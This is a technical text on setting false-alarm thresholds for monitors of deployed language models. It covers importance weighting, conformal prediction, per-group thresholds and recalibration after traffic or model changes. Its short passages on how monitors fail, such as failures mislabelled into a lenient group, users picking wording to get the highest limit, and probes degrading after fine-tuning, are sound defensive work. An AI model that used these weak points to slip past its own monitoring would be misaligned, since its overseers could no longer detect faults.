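The simplest matched set is a random sample of logged traffic. The operator samples whole alarm units, such as messages or tasks, from all the traffic the monitor will cover, over a period long enough to include weekends and other regular cycles. Sampling users instead of messages would give too little weight to the users who send the most messages.

A random sample contains few examples of rare uses. If a legitimate use makes up 1% of traffic, a sample of 3,000 requests will include only about 30 examples of it, too few to show how high its healthy scores go. The operator can add another 270 examples of that use, but the use then makes up 300 of 3,270 examples, or 9.2%. If those examples score high, they will raise the pooled limit, as creative writing did in the three-group example.

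Importance weights prevent this. A group's weight is its share of deployment divided by its share of the calibration set. Each of the 300 examples therefore counts as 1%/9.2%, or 0.109 of an example, and each of the others counts as 1.09. The extra examples represent the rare use better without changing its influence on the limit.

If a retry or a logging error has stored one request several times, the operator should delete the duplicates. But if many users send the same prompt, each of them could get a false alarm, and deleting the copies would make that prompt seem rarer than it is. When the copies have similar scores, the operator can keep one and weight it by the number of times the prompt occurs. This preserves the prompt's share of the traffic without treating the copies as independent examples.

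### Reviewing the extreme scores

The sample may still contain unnoticed failures, which can raise the limit and hide later failures. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring examples, and the lowest-scoring ones too if the band has a lower limit. They should remove an example only if the response itself shows a failure.

Deleting every extreme score without checking it would also remove healthy ones and make the band too narrow. Bashari and colleagues compared the two approaches on six image datasets with a 1% false alarm target. Their automatic method deleted as many top scores as there were failures in the set, a number an operator would not normally know. The table gives the actual false alarm rates.

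| Failures in the calibration set | Nothing removed | Top scores deleted | Only confirmed failures deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Some healthy images scored higher than some failures, so deleting scores removed the wrong examples even when the number deleted was correct. Reviewing the 50 highest-scoring examples kept the rate at or just below its target and raised the detection rate by a relative 17%, 52% and 79% compared with leaving the set unchanged.

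Bashari and colleagues also tried spending the 50 reviews on a random sample and calibrating on the healthy images in it. That monitor detected nothing because it had too few examples to set a 1% threshold. Their guarantee for the better method assumes that the share of the set people review is no larger than the target α, such as 50 of 5,000 examples for a 1% target. In one experiment, the method also worked with more reviews.

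### When the operator cannot keep the logs

Privacy rules or customer contracts may forbid an operator from storing or reading conversations. The threshold calculation needs only a score, a traffic group and an identifier for each alarm unit, so the operator can compute the score while serving the request and then discard the text. But then nobody can check whether an extreme score was a failure, or rescore the examples when the model or the monitor changes. Keeping text only from users who consent avoids both problems, but those users may use the service differently from everyone else.

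Public logs such as WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat can approximate how people write to a general chatbot, and they did this better than curated instructions in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. They are only rough substitutes, even for one another. For example, the thresholds Karne set using LMSYS prompts were too high for WildChat.

Public logs can't represent a company's own system prompt, tools, retrieved documents or very long agent sessions. The logged responses usually come from other models, so the operator has to run its own model on the prompts to compute a score such as entropy. Some of the prompts are attacks, which the operator has to remove. An operator with no better data can start from public logs and recalibrate after a trial run on live traffic.

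A related problem gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when thresholds are chosen on poorly matched data. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tested six scores for deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. For coding texts, thresholds chosen on other coding texts gave an average accuracy of 70.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Thresholds chosen on instruction-following data gave 68.7%, on question answering 67.2% and on mathematics 58.7%. For one of the scores, perplexity, the question-answering threshold did slightly better than the coding threshold, while the mathematics threshold was barely better than guessing.

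Some substitutes work nearly as well as matched data, but an operator without matched data cannot tell which ones. Zhang and colleagues note that matched data are rarely available in practice. They chose their thresholds for accuracy, so their results do not give false alarm rates.

### How the choice of benchmarks affected Entropy Sentinel

Benchmarks are another common substitute for real traffic. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro studied how the choice of benchmarks affects Entropy Sentinel, their monitor for estimating a model's accuracy. The monitor summarises the token entropies and probabilities of each response in up to 17 numbers. A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Averaging these probabilities over many responses to one kind of task estimates the model's accuracy on that task.

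They used ten mathematics and science benchmarks and nine language models. For each model, they trained the classifier on every selection of one to four benchmarks, 385 in all, and estimated accuracy on the others. With one training benchmark, the typical error was 20 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. With four, it was 6 to 16 points, and the result depended much less on which benchmarks they had picked. Four benchmarks also contain more examples than one, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

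Training on one easy and one very hard benchmark gave errors of 3 to 15 points across the nine models, compared with 9 to 19 points for training on two of medium difficulty. Among sets of three benchmarks, errors were lowest when the model answered about 40% to 65% of the training questions correctly, and they were higher for easier or harder sets. The choice of benchmarks changed the typical error by 10 to 15 points, while the type of classifier and other design choices changed it by only about 3.5.

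Memoli Buffa and Del Corro attribute this to the classifier requiring examples of both successes and failures. An alarm threshold set on healthy examples does not require both. Their experiments fit an estimator but set no alarm threshold, so they do not show that a calibration set should span every level of difficulty. Varied data can improve a score and still be harmful when used to set its threshold.

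### Weighting the examples an operator has

Suppose a calibration set contains 900 chat and 100 coding examples, but deployment is 70% chat and 30% coding. To match deployment, each chat example gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each coding example gets a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. The chat examples then count as 700 and the coding examples as 300.

To find a weighted quantile, the operator sorts the scores and adds up weights instead of counting examples. The threshold is the lowest score t for which

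Σ wᵢ · 1{sᵢ > t} ≤ α · Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of example i, sᵢ is its score, and the left side adds up the weights of the examples above t. With a total weight of 1,000 and a 1% target, examples with a combined weight of up to 10 may lie above the threshold. In the three-group example, a 90:10 set without weights gave a limit of 2.89 and a false alarm rate of 2.6%. With these weights, the limit should be close to 3.35 and the rate close to 1%.

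Unequal weights make the set less informative than its size suggests. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is 1,000²/(900 × 0.605 + 100 × 9), or about 692, so the weighted set is roughly as informative as 692 examples drawn in the deployment mix.

Even this is too optimistic for an upper limit. Three coding examples have a combined weight of 9, out of an allowance of 10, so a few coding scores determine the threshold. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the precision depends mainly on the weights of the examples beyond the threshold. Here, the large-sample variance formula gives the false alarm rate a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points, the same as with about 340 correctly mixed examples.

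Discarding chat examples at random until the mix is right, which leaves 233 chat and 100 coding examples, would work almost as well as weighting. Weighting is still preferable because two people who discard at random from the same data will get different thresholds. Collecting about 286 more coding examples would be better than either, since the operator could then keep all 900 chat examples in a 70:30 set of nearly 1,300.

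### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of weighting into a method with a coverage guarantee. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the ranks of past scores, and its coverage is the share of new scores that stay within the threshold. A coverage of 90% means a 10% false alarm rate.

As in conformal risk control, the next case is counted as if it were certain to raise an alarm, but here it counts at its own weight. In the chat and coding example, a new coding request uses 3 of the allowance of 10, so at most two coding examples may lie above its threshold. A new chat request uses 0.78, so up to three coding examples may lie above its threshold. If the weights are correct, the false alarm rate is at most α on average over calibration sets.

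Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They drew test data with a different mix of conditions from the calibration data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. With a target of 90%, average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the correct ones, which corresponds to a drop in the false alarm rate from 17.8% to 9.2%. The results varied more across repetitions than in a test where the mix did not change, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

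When the groups are known, their shares are enough to calculate the weights. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that if the operator has the list of inputs to score, it can use the groups' proportions in that list, and the guarantee holds on average over those inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that reveals only what fraction of its patients share a sensitive trait. A second hospital can use that fraction to weight its own data if patients with the same trait are otherwise alike in both places. Similarly, a customer could tell an operator that 30% of its requests are about coding without sharing any of them.

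If there are no obvious groups, a classifier can estimate the weights. The operator labels calibration inputs 0 and recent deployment inputs 1, and trains the classifier to separate them. If it gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the weight is proportional to

p / (1 − p).

An input with p = 0.75 gets three times the weight of one with p = 0.5. The deployment inputs need no review, because the classifier uses them only to learn what traffic looks like. On the wing data, weights from two types of classifier each gave average coverage of 91.0%.

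Those data had only five input variables, while a prompt can contain thousands of words. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that weights estimated from raw prompts are unreliable, so they convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and train the classifier on the embeddings. They also replace the next case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives one threshold for a whole batch of traffic.

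They tested this on 16 language models answering multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Without weights, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models' median coverage was also below it. Weighting raised the median for all 16 models, with the largest gains where unweighted coverage was furthest below the target, but some pairs still missed it. None of these experiments tested a monitor of free-form responses, and Lin and colleagues say that open-ended text would need new scores and new ways of testing.

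### Where weighting fails

Reweighting can only change the influence of examples already in the calibration set. If the set contains chat but no coding, reweighting the chat examples will not show what scores to expect from coding when nothing is wrong. A classifier trained to tell deployment requests from calibration examples can help find such gaps. If it separates some deployment requests with near certainty, they probably belong to a kind of use missing from the calibration set, and the operator should collect examples of it.

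Uses that are present but scarce in the calibration data get extreme weights. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of deployment, so each of its examples has a weight of about 21. A calibration set of 10,000 examples contains five from this subgroup, with a combined weight of 105. The effective sample size is still about 8,300, because nearly all the other weights are equal. But with a 1% target the allowance is only 100, so if this subgroup scores highest, the limit is the lowest of its five scores.

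Capping the weights makes the limit steadier but introduces a known error. With a cap of 10, the five examples would count as 50, and the limit would fall until all five and about 50 ordinary examples were above it. It would then flag the whole subgroup and about 0.5% of everything else, for a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. An operator can calculate how large this error could be, and choose the cap, before reviewing any examples.

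Stronger guarantees need more data when weights are large. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, one of Pournaderi's general bounds needs at least 1,100 examples to give any threshold if weights can reach 4, compared with about 270 if all weights are equal. The formulas of Lin and colleagues imply that their method can never set a 1% threshold when the effective sample size is below 99, and is guaranteed to be able to set one only when that size reaches about 9,800.

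Estimated weights can also be extreme by accident. One of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they kept all its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. To see how much an estimated threshold might vary, an operator can resample the calibration data many times and recompute the threshold each time. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that, for standard statistical models of the weights, the operator must also re-estimate the weights each time, because holding them fixed gives the wrong spread. The result requires the average squared weight to be finite. Otherwise the threshold improves more slowly as the calibration set grows, and the usual margins of error are invalid.

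Finally, weighting assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines this case, covariate shift, as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and outcome the same. A new model version, system prompt or temperature can change the score the same request normally gets. In the tests by Doula and Mühlhäuser, the questions were identical, so a classifier comparing them would have found no difference, and every weight would have been 1. After such a change, the operator has to score the examples again under the new settings.

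### Thresholds for a range of mixes

An operator who doesn't know the future mix can choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within its target for every mix in a stated range. With two groups, the overall rate changes linearly with their shares, so it is highest at one end of the range. The operator only has to calculate the threshold at each end and use the higher one.

The operator can cover every possible mix by setting a separate threshold for each group and applying the highest to all traffic. Doula and Mühlhäuser do this for temperature and quantization settings, and prove that the guarantee holds under each setting and any mixture of them. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a more general rule that also works when each group has its own score. The rule compares a new case with each group's calibration examples and, in monitoring terms, raises an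 alarm only if the case is unusual for every group.

The table shows the downside of this protection in the three-group example. Actual traffic is 70% chat and 30% coding in every row, and the target is 1%.

| Mixes covered | Upper limit | Normal traffic flagged | Faulty chat detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30% coding | 3.35 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 20% to 50% coding | 3.56 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Any mix of chat and coding | 3.83 | 0.3% | 57% |
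| Any mix that may include creative writing | 6.33 | under 0.0001% | 1% |

Using a range based on past variation in traffic reduces detection by 7 percentage points here, and covering every mix of the two groups reduces it by 17. The last row has the same problem as an overly broad calibration set, since it protects creative writers whom the service does not have.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to reduce this excess caution by inferring which settings had probably produced each output and using the highest threshold among only those settings. The inference can be wrong, so part of the error allowance has to cover its mistakes. This makes the individual thresholds stricter, and the method can end up even more cautious than using the highest threshold for everything.

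## Separate thresholds for separate kinds of traffic

An operator who can tell which traffic group a request belongs to can set a separate threshold for each group. In the three-group example, chat can have a threshold of 2.33 and coding a threshold of 3.83. Each group then has a false alarm rate of 1%, and the monitor catches 95% of faulty chat responses, compared with 74% under the pooled threshold of 3.35. The table also includes a second failure, which raises the average coding score from 1.5 to 5.5.

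| | One limit (3.35) | Separate limits (2.33 and 3.83) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat flagged | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Coding flagged | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| All normal traffic flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Faulty chat detected | 74% | 95% |
| Faulty coding detected | 98% | 95% |

Separate limits catch slightly fewer coding failures, because the coding limit goes up. The overall false alarm rate stays the same, but the operator can lower it by giving up some of the improvement in catching faulty chat. With a 0.5% target in each group, the limits are 2.58 for chat and 4.08 for coding. The monitor then raises half as many false alarms as with the pooled limit and still catches 92% of faulty chat.

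Group limits also flag the same share of normal traffic when the mix of traffic changes. If coding grew from 30% to 60% of requests, the pooled limit would flag twice as much normal traffic, but the separate limits would still flag 1%. Adding a group also doesn't make failures in the others harder to catch. When creative writing makes up 5% of real traffic and has its own limit of 6.33, the chat limit stays at 2.33 and catches 95% of faulty chat, while the pooled limit catches 20%.

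### Calibrating each group on its own examples

The standard algorithm for this is Mondrian conformal prediction. The operator chooses a rule that puts every case in exactly one group and applies it to the calibration set. When a new case arrives, the monitor compares its score only with the n_g calibration scores from the same group and computes

p = (1 + number of those scores at or above the new one) / (n_g + 1).

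The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is at most the target α. With 299 chat examples and a 1% target, a chat response raises an alarm if no more than two of the examples score at least as high as it does.

The usual conformal guarantee then applies within each group, so each group's false alarm rate is at most α on average over calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* allows the grouping to depend on the input, the outcome or both. To detect AI-generated text, *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) divides the calibration texts into length ranges of equal width and gives each range its own threshold.

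The guarantee for a group doesn't extend to smaller groups within it. WildChat and LMSYS both consist of ordinary chatbot conversations, but when Karne set thresholds to flag 1% of WildChat prompts, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS prompts. A single "chat" group may therefore be too coarse.

### Rescaling the scores instead

Another option is to keep one threshold and adjust the scores. The monitor subtracts the group's normal mean and divides by its normal standard deviation:

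z = (s − μ_g) / σ_g.

In the example, one limit of 2.33 on z gives the same result as separate limits of 2.33 and 3.83 on the original scores.

Rescaling needs fewer examples from each group because a mean is easier to estimate than an extreme quantile. Suppose the operator has only 20 examples of creative writing, too few to set a 1% quantile threshold, but knows from the other groups that the standard deviation is 1. The standard error of the mean is 0.22, so the false alarm rate for creative writing would typically be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

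This works only if the score distribution has the same shape in every group. If one group's scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, 3.6% of them would be more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the means and standard deviations come from separate reference data, a conformal threshold on z still limits the false alarm rate for all traffic together, but it doesn't guarantee a limit for each group.

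Rescaling can even work without group labels. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) does this for monitors that listen for abnormal sounds. Normal recordings made under different conditions can form clusters of different densities, so a distance that is unusual in a tight cluster may be ordinary in a loose one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives a general form of the adjustment:

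score(x) = min over y of [log D(x, y) − γ log((1/K) Σ D(y, y_k))].

Here D is distance, y is a normal reference example, and y₁ to y_K are its K nearest neighbours in the reference set. When γ is 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the recording's distance from y to the average distance between y and its neighbours. For a recording at a distance of 2 from y, the ratio is 4 if the neighbours are 0.5 away on average, but only 1 if they are 2 away. If a rare group has fewer than K + 1 reference examples, some of the neighbours must come from other groups. That makes the average distance too large and the score too low, which could hide failures.

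In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) built group differences into the score itself. They looked for machine-written text in eight kinds of writing, such as news, recipes and reviews, and aimed to flag only 0.1% of human texts. One classifier for all eight caught 28.8% of the machine-written texts. Separate classifiers, which standardised their inputs using the mean and spread for each kind of writing, caught 47.7%. They also weighted the inputs differently, so rescaling may not explain the whole gain. The existing Binoculars score, applied to cleaned-up text, did better than either version, catching 50.5%. Combining that score with the separate classifiers raised detection to 55.5%, still with a single threshold.

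Rescaling can't fix a score that separates normal from abnormal cases differently in each group. *Lev-3B* (2026) tested this with a small model that finds anomalies in computer logs. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. On logs from a new system, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 43.3, and a threshold tuned on three other systems gave 28.4. F1 fell to 18.2 when the tuned threshold was moved to flag the same share of the new logs as of the old ones. An adjustment based on the median and spread of the scores gave an F1 no more than 0.3 points below the fixed threshold's. These adjustments used unlabelled logs, so differences in how common anomalies were could have distorted them. A monitor should therefore take its group means and spreads from examples known to be normal.

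### Overlapping groups and continuous features

A single request can be in Spanish, about coding and very long, but the Mondrian method puts each request in only one group. Separate thresholds for every combination of ten languages, five uses and four length ranges would require 200 groups. Each group needs at least 99 examples for an average false alarm rate of 1%, so 200 groups would need at least 19,800 examples.

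In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) allow groups to overlap. Their threshold for a case x adds up one term for each group it belongs to:

τ(x) = Σ β_G · 1{x ∈ G}.

The 200 combinations now need only 19 terms: ten for language, five for use and four for length. Quantile regression finds these terms by minimising the pinball loss, which is (1 − α)(S − θ) for a score S above its threshold θ and α(θ − S) for one below it. With a 1% target, a score one unit above its threshold adds 99 times as much loss as a score one unit below. The total loss is lowest when about 1% of scores are above their thresholds, and because each group has its own term, this holds within every group.

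Ordinary quantile regression fits the terms to the calibration examples alone. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, it flagged too many new cases when the number of terms reached 5% to 10% of the number of examples. Their method also includes the new case's score in the fit. Applied to monitoring, it would raise an alarm only if that score still exceeded the resulting threshold.

The false alarm rate is then at most α in every group on average, however the groups overlap. If scores are continuous, it is also at least

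α − d / ((n + 1) · w),

where d is the number of groups, n the number of calibration examples and w the group's share of traffic. With 19 groups, 10,000 examples and a 1% target, a group with 20% of traffic has a rate between 0.05% and 1%. For a group with 5% of traffic, the lower bound is below zero, so the formula can't rule out a threshold that is much too high. A randomised version of the method makes the rate exactly α in every group.

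Adding a term for prompt length lets the threshold change gradually instead of jumping at the edge of a length range. The guarantee then also covers some changes in traffic, such as one where each prompt becomes more common in proportion to its length. For more flexible curves, Gibbs and colleagues can't guarantee a rate of α, but they can estimate the actual rate under a given change. Earlier work showed that no method can guarantee exactly α for every individual input from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

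Sometimes the operator knows only that a request is, say, 70% likely to be about coding. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups with such fractional membership, including groups defined by unobserved attributes. Its guarantee depends on a condition linking the membership information to the score.

### Results by language

The clearest measurements on language-model text come from watermark detection. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking methods on three model families in eleven languages. They compared one threshold calibrated on unmarked text from all the languages with a separate threshold for each language, each with a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

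With the Unigram watermark on Gemma, the shared threshold detected no watermarked text, while separate thresholds detected 79.9% on average. With the XSIR watermark on Qwen, separate thresholds raised detection from 21.5% to 79.4%. But for the other four watermarking methods, the two approaches never differed by more than 3.4 percentage points. How much separate thresholds help depends on how much the healthy scores vary between groups.

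The two large gains had different causes. Some Gemma calibration texts were in the wrong language and had raised the shared threshold from 4.53 to 14.14. After Nemecek and colleagues removed them, the shared threshold detected 98.7% of watermarked text, more than separate thresholds had before the clean-up. The same clean-up did not help XSIR on Qwen, where detection with the shared threshold stayed at about 21%. An operator who sees a large gain from grouping should therefore check the calibration set for bad examples before adding more thresholds.

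### Results by domain

Separate thresholds can still be badly calibrated. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) screened training data for machine-generated text, with a separate threshold for each of six domains. Their simple version used the same 15 clean documents to define the normal pattern and to set the threshold. With a target of flagging 5% of clean documents, it flagged 21.1% in the encyclopedic, legal and clinical domains, 10.0% in general web text, 7.8% in source code and none in news. Lowering the target to 1% hardly changed these rates.

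Fifteen examples are too few for a 5% target. Even if the threshold is the highest of 15 independent scores, the average false alarm rate is 1/16, or 6.3%. Reusing the documents that defined the normal pattern probably lowered the threshold further.

Myakala and colleagues then set the thresholds by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples with replacement, from a separate pool of 100 clean documents per domain. The false alarm rates fell to between 4.4% and 6.7% for the 5% target and between 0% and 2.2% for the 1% target. Bootstrapping may not be the only reason they fell, because the new version also used more data and kept it separate from the reference data.

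In these tests, templates generated all the text except the source code, which came from the project's own repository. Real legal or clinical writing is more varied. Myakala and colleagues also did not compare separate thresholds with a pooled one, so their results show how to calibrate a group threshold but not how much grouping helps.

In the *HalluScan* benchmark, Cherif (2026) tested six methods of detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in the answers of four small language models. Cherif tuned the thresholds on labelled answers to maximise F1 and moved them between domains. The table shows the average F1 across the six methods.

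| Source of the threshold | Commonsense questions | Open-domain questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Different hallucination rates may explain why thresholds from the open-domain and scientific questions appear to transfer well to each other and very badly to commonsense questions. Hallucinations made up 2.5% of the commonsense answers, 74% of the open-domain answers and 93% of the scientific answers. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of hallucinations, so it would score 0.05, 0.85 and 0.96 on the three domains. The tuned thresholds did no better than this on open-domain and scientific questions, even when they came from the same domain.

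Cherif also attributes the pattern mainly to these base rates and recommends a separate threshold for each domain. However, the results are weak evidence for separate alarm thresholds because they do not include false alarm rates and the commonsense answers contained only five hallucinations.

### Small groups and partial pooling

A small group may not have enough examples for its own threshold, even when it needs one. With a 5% target, one of Gao's agent monitors flagged 2.67% of all safe test cases but 14.29% of those involving Slack, the workplace chat program. The Slack rate came from only two false alarms in 14 cases, and the groups had too few examples to guarantee a separate threshold for each.

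*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) shows what can happen when small groups get separate thresholds. Rafe and Das used survey data to predict Americans' views on AI, producing a set of likely answers for each person. They aimed for 10% of the true answers to fall outside these sets, equivalent to a 10% false alarm rate. The 12 groups, defined by race and education, each had between 32 and 355 calibration examples.

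Over 100 random splits of the data, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates averaged 13.5 percentage points with one threshold and 14.7 with separate thresholds. But each group's error rate, averaged over all the splits, ranged from 7.7% to 13.3% with one threshold and from 6.5% to 10.3% with separate ones. Separate thresholds reduced the lasting differences between groups but made the results vary more between splits. Both effects matter because an operator has only one calibration set.

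Partial pooling is a compromise. Rafe and Das put each group's threshold between its own estimate τ_g and the pooled threshold τ:

τ_partial = w · τ_g + (1 − w) · τ, where w = n_g / (n_g + 50).

The smallest group's own estimate got a weight of 0.39, and the largest group's got 0.88. This reduced the average gap to 13.3 points, barely better than a single threshold. In the three-group example, 100 coding examples would get a weight of 0.67. If their own limit were exactly 3.83, the partially pooled limit would be 3.67, which would flag 1.5% of coding responses, compared with 3.2% for the pooled limit.

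The method has no formal guarantee, because an average of two thresholds no longer corresponds to a rank among the calibration scores. The constant 50 is also not right for every group. According to the derivation by Rafe and Das, when the whole calibration set is large, the best constant is about

σ² / b²,

where σ²/n_g is the variance of the group's estimated threshold and b is the distance between the group's true threshold and the pooled one. For a 1% limit on normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, σ² is about 13.9. The best constant is then about 60 for coding, whose limit is close to the pooled one, but less than 2 for creative writing, whose limit is 3 points higher. With only 20 creative examples and a constant of 50, the partially pooled limit would be about 4.2 even if the group's own estimate were perfect. It would flag 42% of healthy creative responses.

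### Wrong labels and disguised failures

Group thresholds also depend on correct labels. Suppose a classifier mistakes 10% of coding requests for chat. The chat threshold of 2.33 flags 20.4% of those requests, so the overall false alarm rate for coding rises from 1% to 2.9%. If the classifier instead labels a faulty chat response as coding, that response has only a 57% chance of raising an alarm.

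The operator can restore the false alarm rates by labelling the calibration examples with the same classifier and leaving its mistakes uncorrected. Some coding examples then end up in the chat group and raise its limit to about 2.6. Each labelled group again has a false alarm rate of 1%, but detection of faulty chat falls from 95% to 92%. The guarantee applies to the groups as the classifier labels them, which may differ from the groups the operator intended.

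A failure can also change the label. If a chat model starts to ramble and the classifier labels its response as creative writing, the monitor applies the limit of 6.33 and catches only 1% of such failures. Language labels can cause the same problem. If a model mistakenly answers a Hindi question in English, a monitor that takes the language label from the response will compare that response with healthy English answers.

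It is safer to assign the group before the model responds, using the request, the customer's account or the part of the product that sent it. Cui and colleagues note that a web platform already knows whether a post came from a forum, a review page or a comment box. Users can still exploit labels based on the request if they can choose wording that puts them in the group with the highest limit.

### When one threshold is better

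More thresholds can make detection worse. When Cui and colleagues replaced the single threshold on the cleaned-up Binoculars score with separate thresholds for different text lengths, the share of machine-written texts detected fell from 50.5% to 46.7%. The separate thresholds were also slightly stricter, with five false alarms among 7,521 human texts instead of seven. A likely reason is too little data, because a 0.1% false-alarm target needs at least 999 examples per group and the calibration set had only 3,000 in total.

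One threshold is also enough when groups have similar healthy scores, or when the score already adjusts for their differences, as ConfGuard's did for engines under different operating conditions. The operator should still measure each group's false alarm rate. Cui and colleagues used a single threshold and required the 95% upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate to be at most 1% in every section. Several competing detectors failed this check.

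A group is worth separating when its own limit differs from the pooled limit by clearly more than sampling error. In the three-group example, the coding limit is 0.48 above the pooled limit. With 300 coding examples, the standard error of the coding limit is about 0.22, so the difference is large enough to justify a separate threshold. With 50 examples, the standard error is about 0.53, and the operator could not tell whether a difference of 0.48 was real.

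## Updating thresholds as traffic changes

A calibration set that matches deployment today will not match it forever. New customers bring new uses, and existing users change what they ask for. Some changes follow cycles, such as the week or the school year. Operators also edit the system prompt, add tools and replace the model. Thresholds often stay the same despite these changes. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, note that operators of cloud systems usually derive thresholds from past data and leave them in place for long periods.

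Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured the effect using WildChat messages. A monitor checked once a week for groups of accounts asking unusually similar questions. Thresholds set on early weeks for a 1% false alarm rate flagged 12% of later normal weeks.

Khilar also compared two ways of building new calibration data from past traffic. Drawing individual accounts at random failed because ordinary users often act together. For example, hundreds of students can bring the same problems to a chatbot before a homework deadline. Random draws break up these groups, so the calibration scores come out too low. Resampling whole past weeks kept the groups intact and worked better.

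### When the model changes

A planned model change is the easiest kind to handle because the operator knows when it happens. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, tested a system that answers each question with a set of options, leaving out any whose score exceeds a threshold. Leaving out the correct answer is equivalent to a false alarm, and the target rate for this error was 10%. When they replaced the model with a smaller one, the error rate was 16.4% with a threshold based on the old model's scores and 9.9% with one based on fresh data from the new model.

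Alarm rules for whole conversations can transfer just as badly between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. Another caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 of the 12 stable conversations on Llama and 3 of the 12 on Gemma.

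After a model update, the score itself may need repair. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them, unchanged, on the same held-out prompts before and after updating the models, so any difference came from the update. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a smaller dataset, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Quantization did so in only 0.8% to 3.3%.

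Duan then ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of each model and fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but the operator would still have to set the threshold again. The same applies after quantization, even when AUROC barely changes.

### Rolling and delayed windows

For gradual changes, the simplest rule is a rolling window, in which the operator recalculates the threshold at regular intervals from only the most recent scores. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated language-model agents that learned from one another. Limits fixed on an early period repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents' normal behaviour changed, while limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly did not.

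A short window follows changes quickly but contains fewer examples. At 50,000 responses a day, eight weeks of traffic contain 2.8 million responses, which is plenty if the alarm unit is a single response. If the unit is a week, the same window contains only eight examples, and even a threshold at the highest of the eight scores has an average false alarm rate of 1/9, or 11%.

The window should also cover whole traffic cycles. On Monday, a threshold based on the previous 24 hours would reflect Sunday's traffic. A seven-day window avoids this problem, but even a longer window can miss seasonal changes. In early September, an eight-week window still consists mostly of summer traffic, so logs from the previous September would match the season better. The operator would have to run those prompts through the current model, since the old scores probably came from an earlier one.

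A delayed window leaves out the most recent traffic, so a new fault cannot immediately affect the threshold meant to catch it. The shortest useful delay excludes only the current period from its own baseline. Khilar used this delay throughout, scoring each week against reference data from the previous four weeks and setting the threshold from the previous eight.

With these rolling thresholds, one of Khilar's detectors had a false alarm rate of 0.7%, but the others ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. The detector with the lowest rate used the ratio of two measurements on the same group of accounts, so weekly changes that affected both largely cancelled out. The choice of score therefore mattered even with rolling thresholds. These rates are rough because the test period lasted only 24 weeks. Khilar calculates that even zero false alarms in 24 weeks would be compatible with a true rate of about 12%.

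### Adaptive conformal inference

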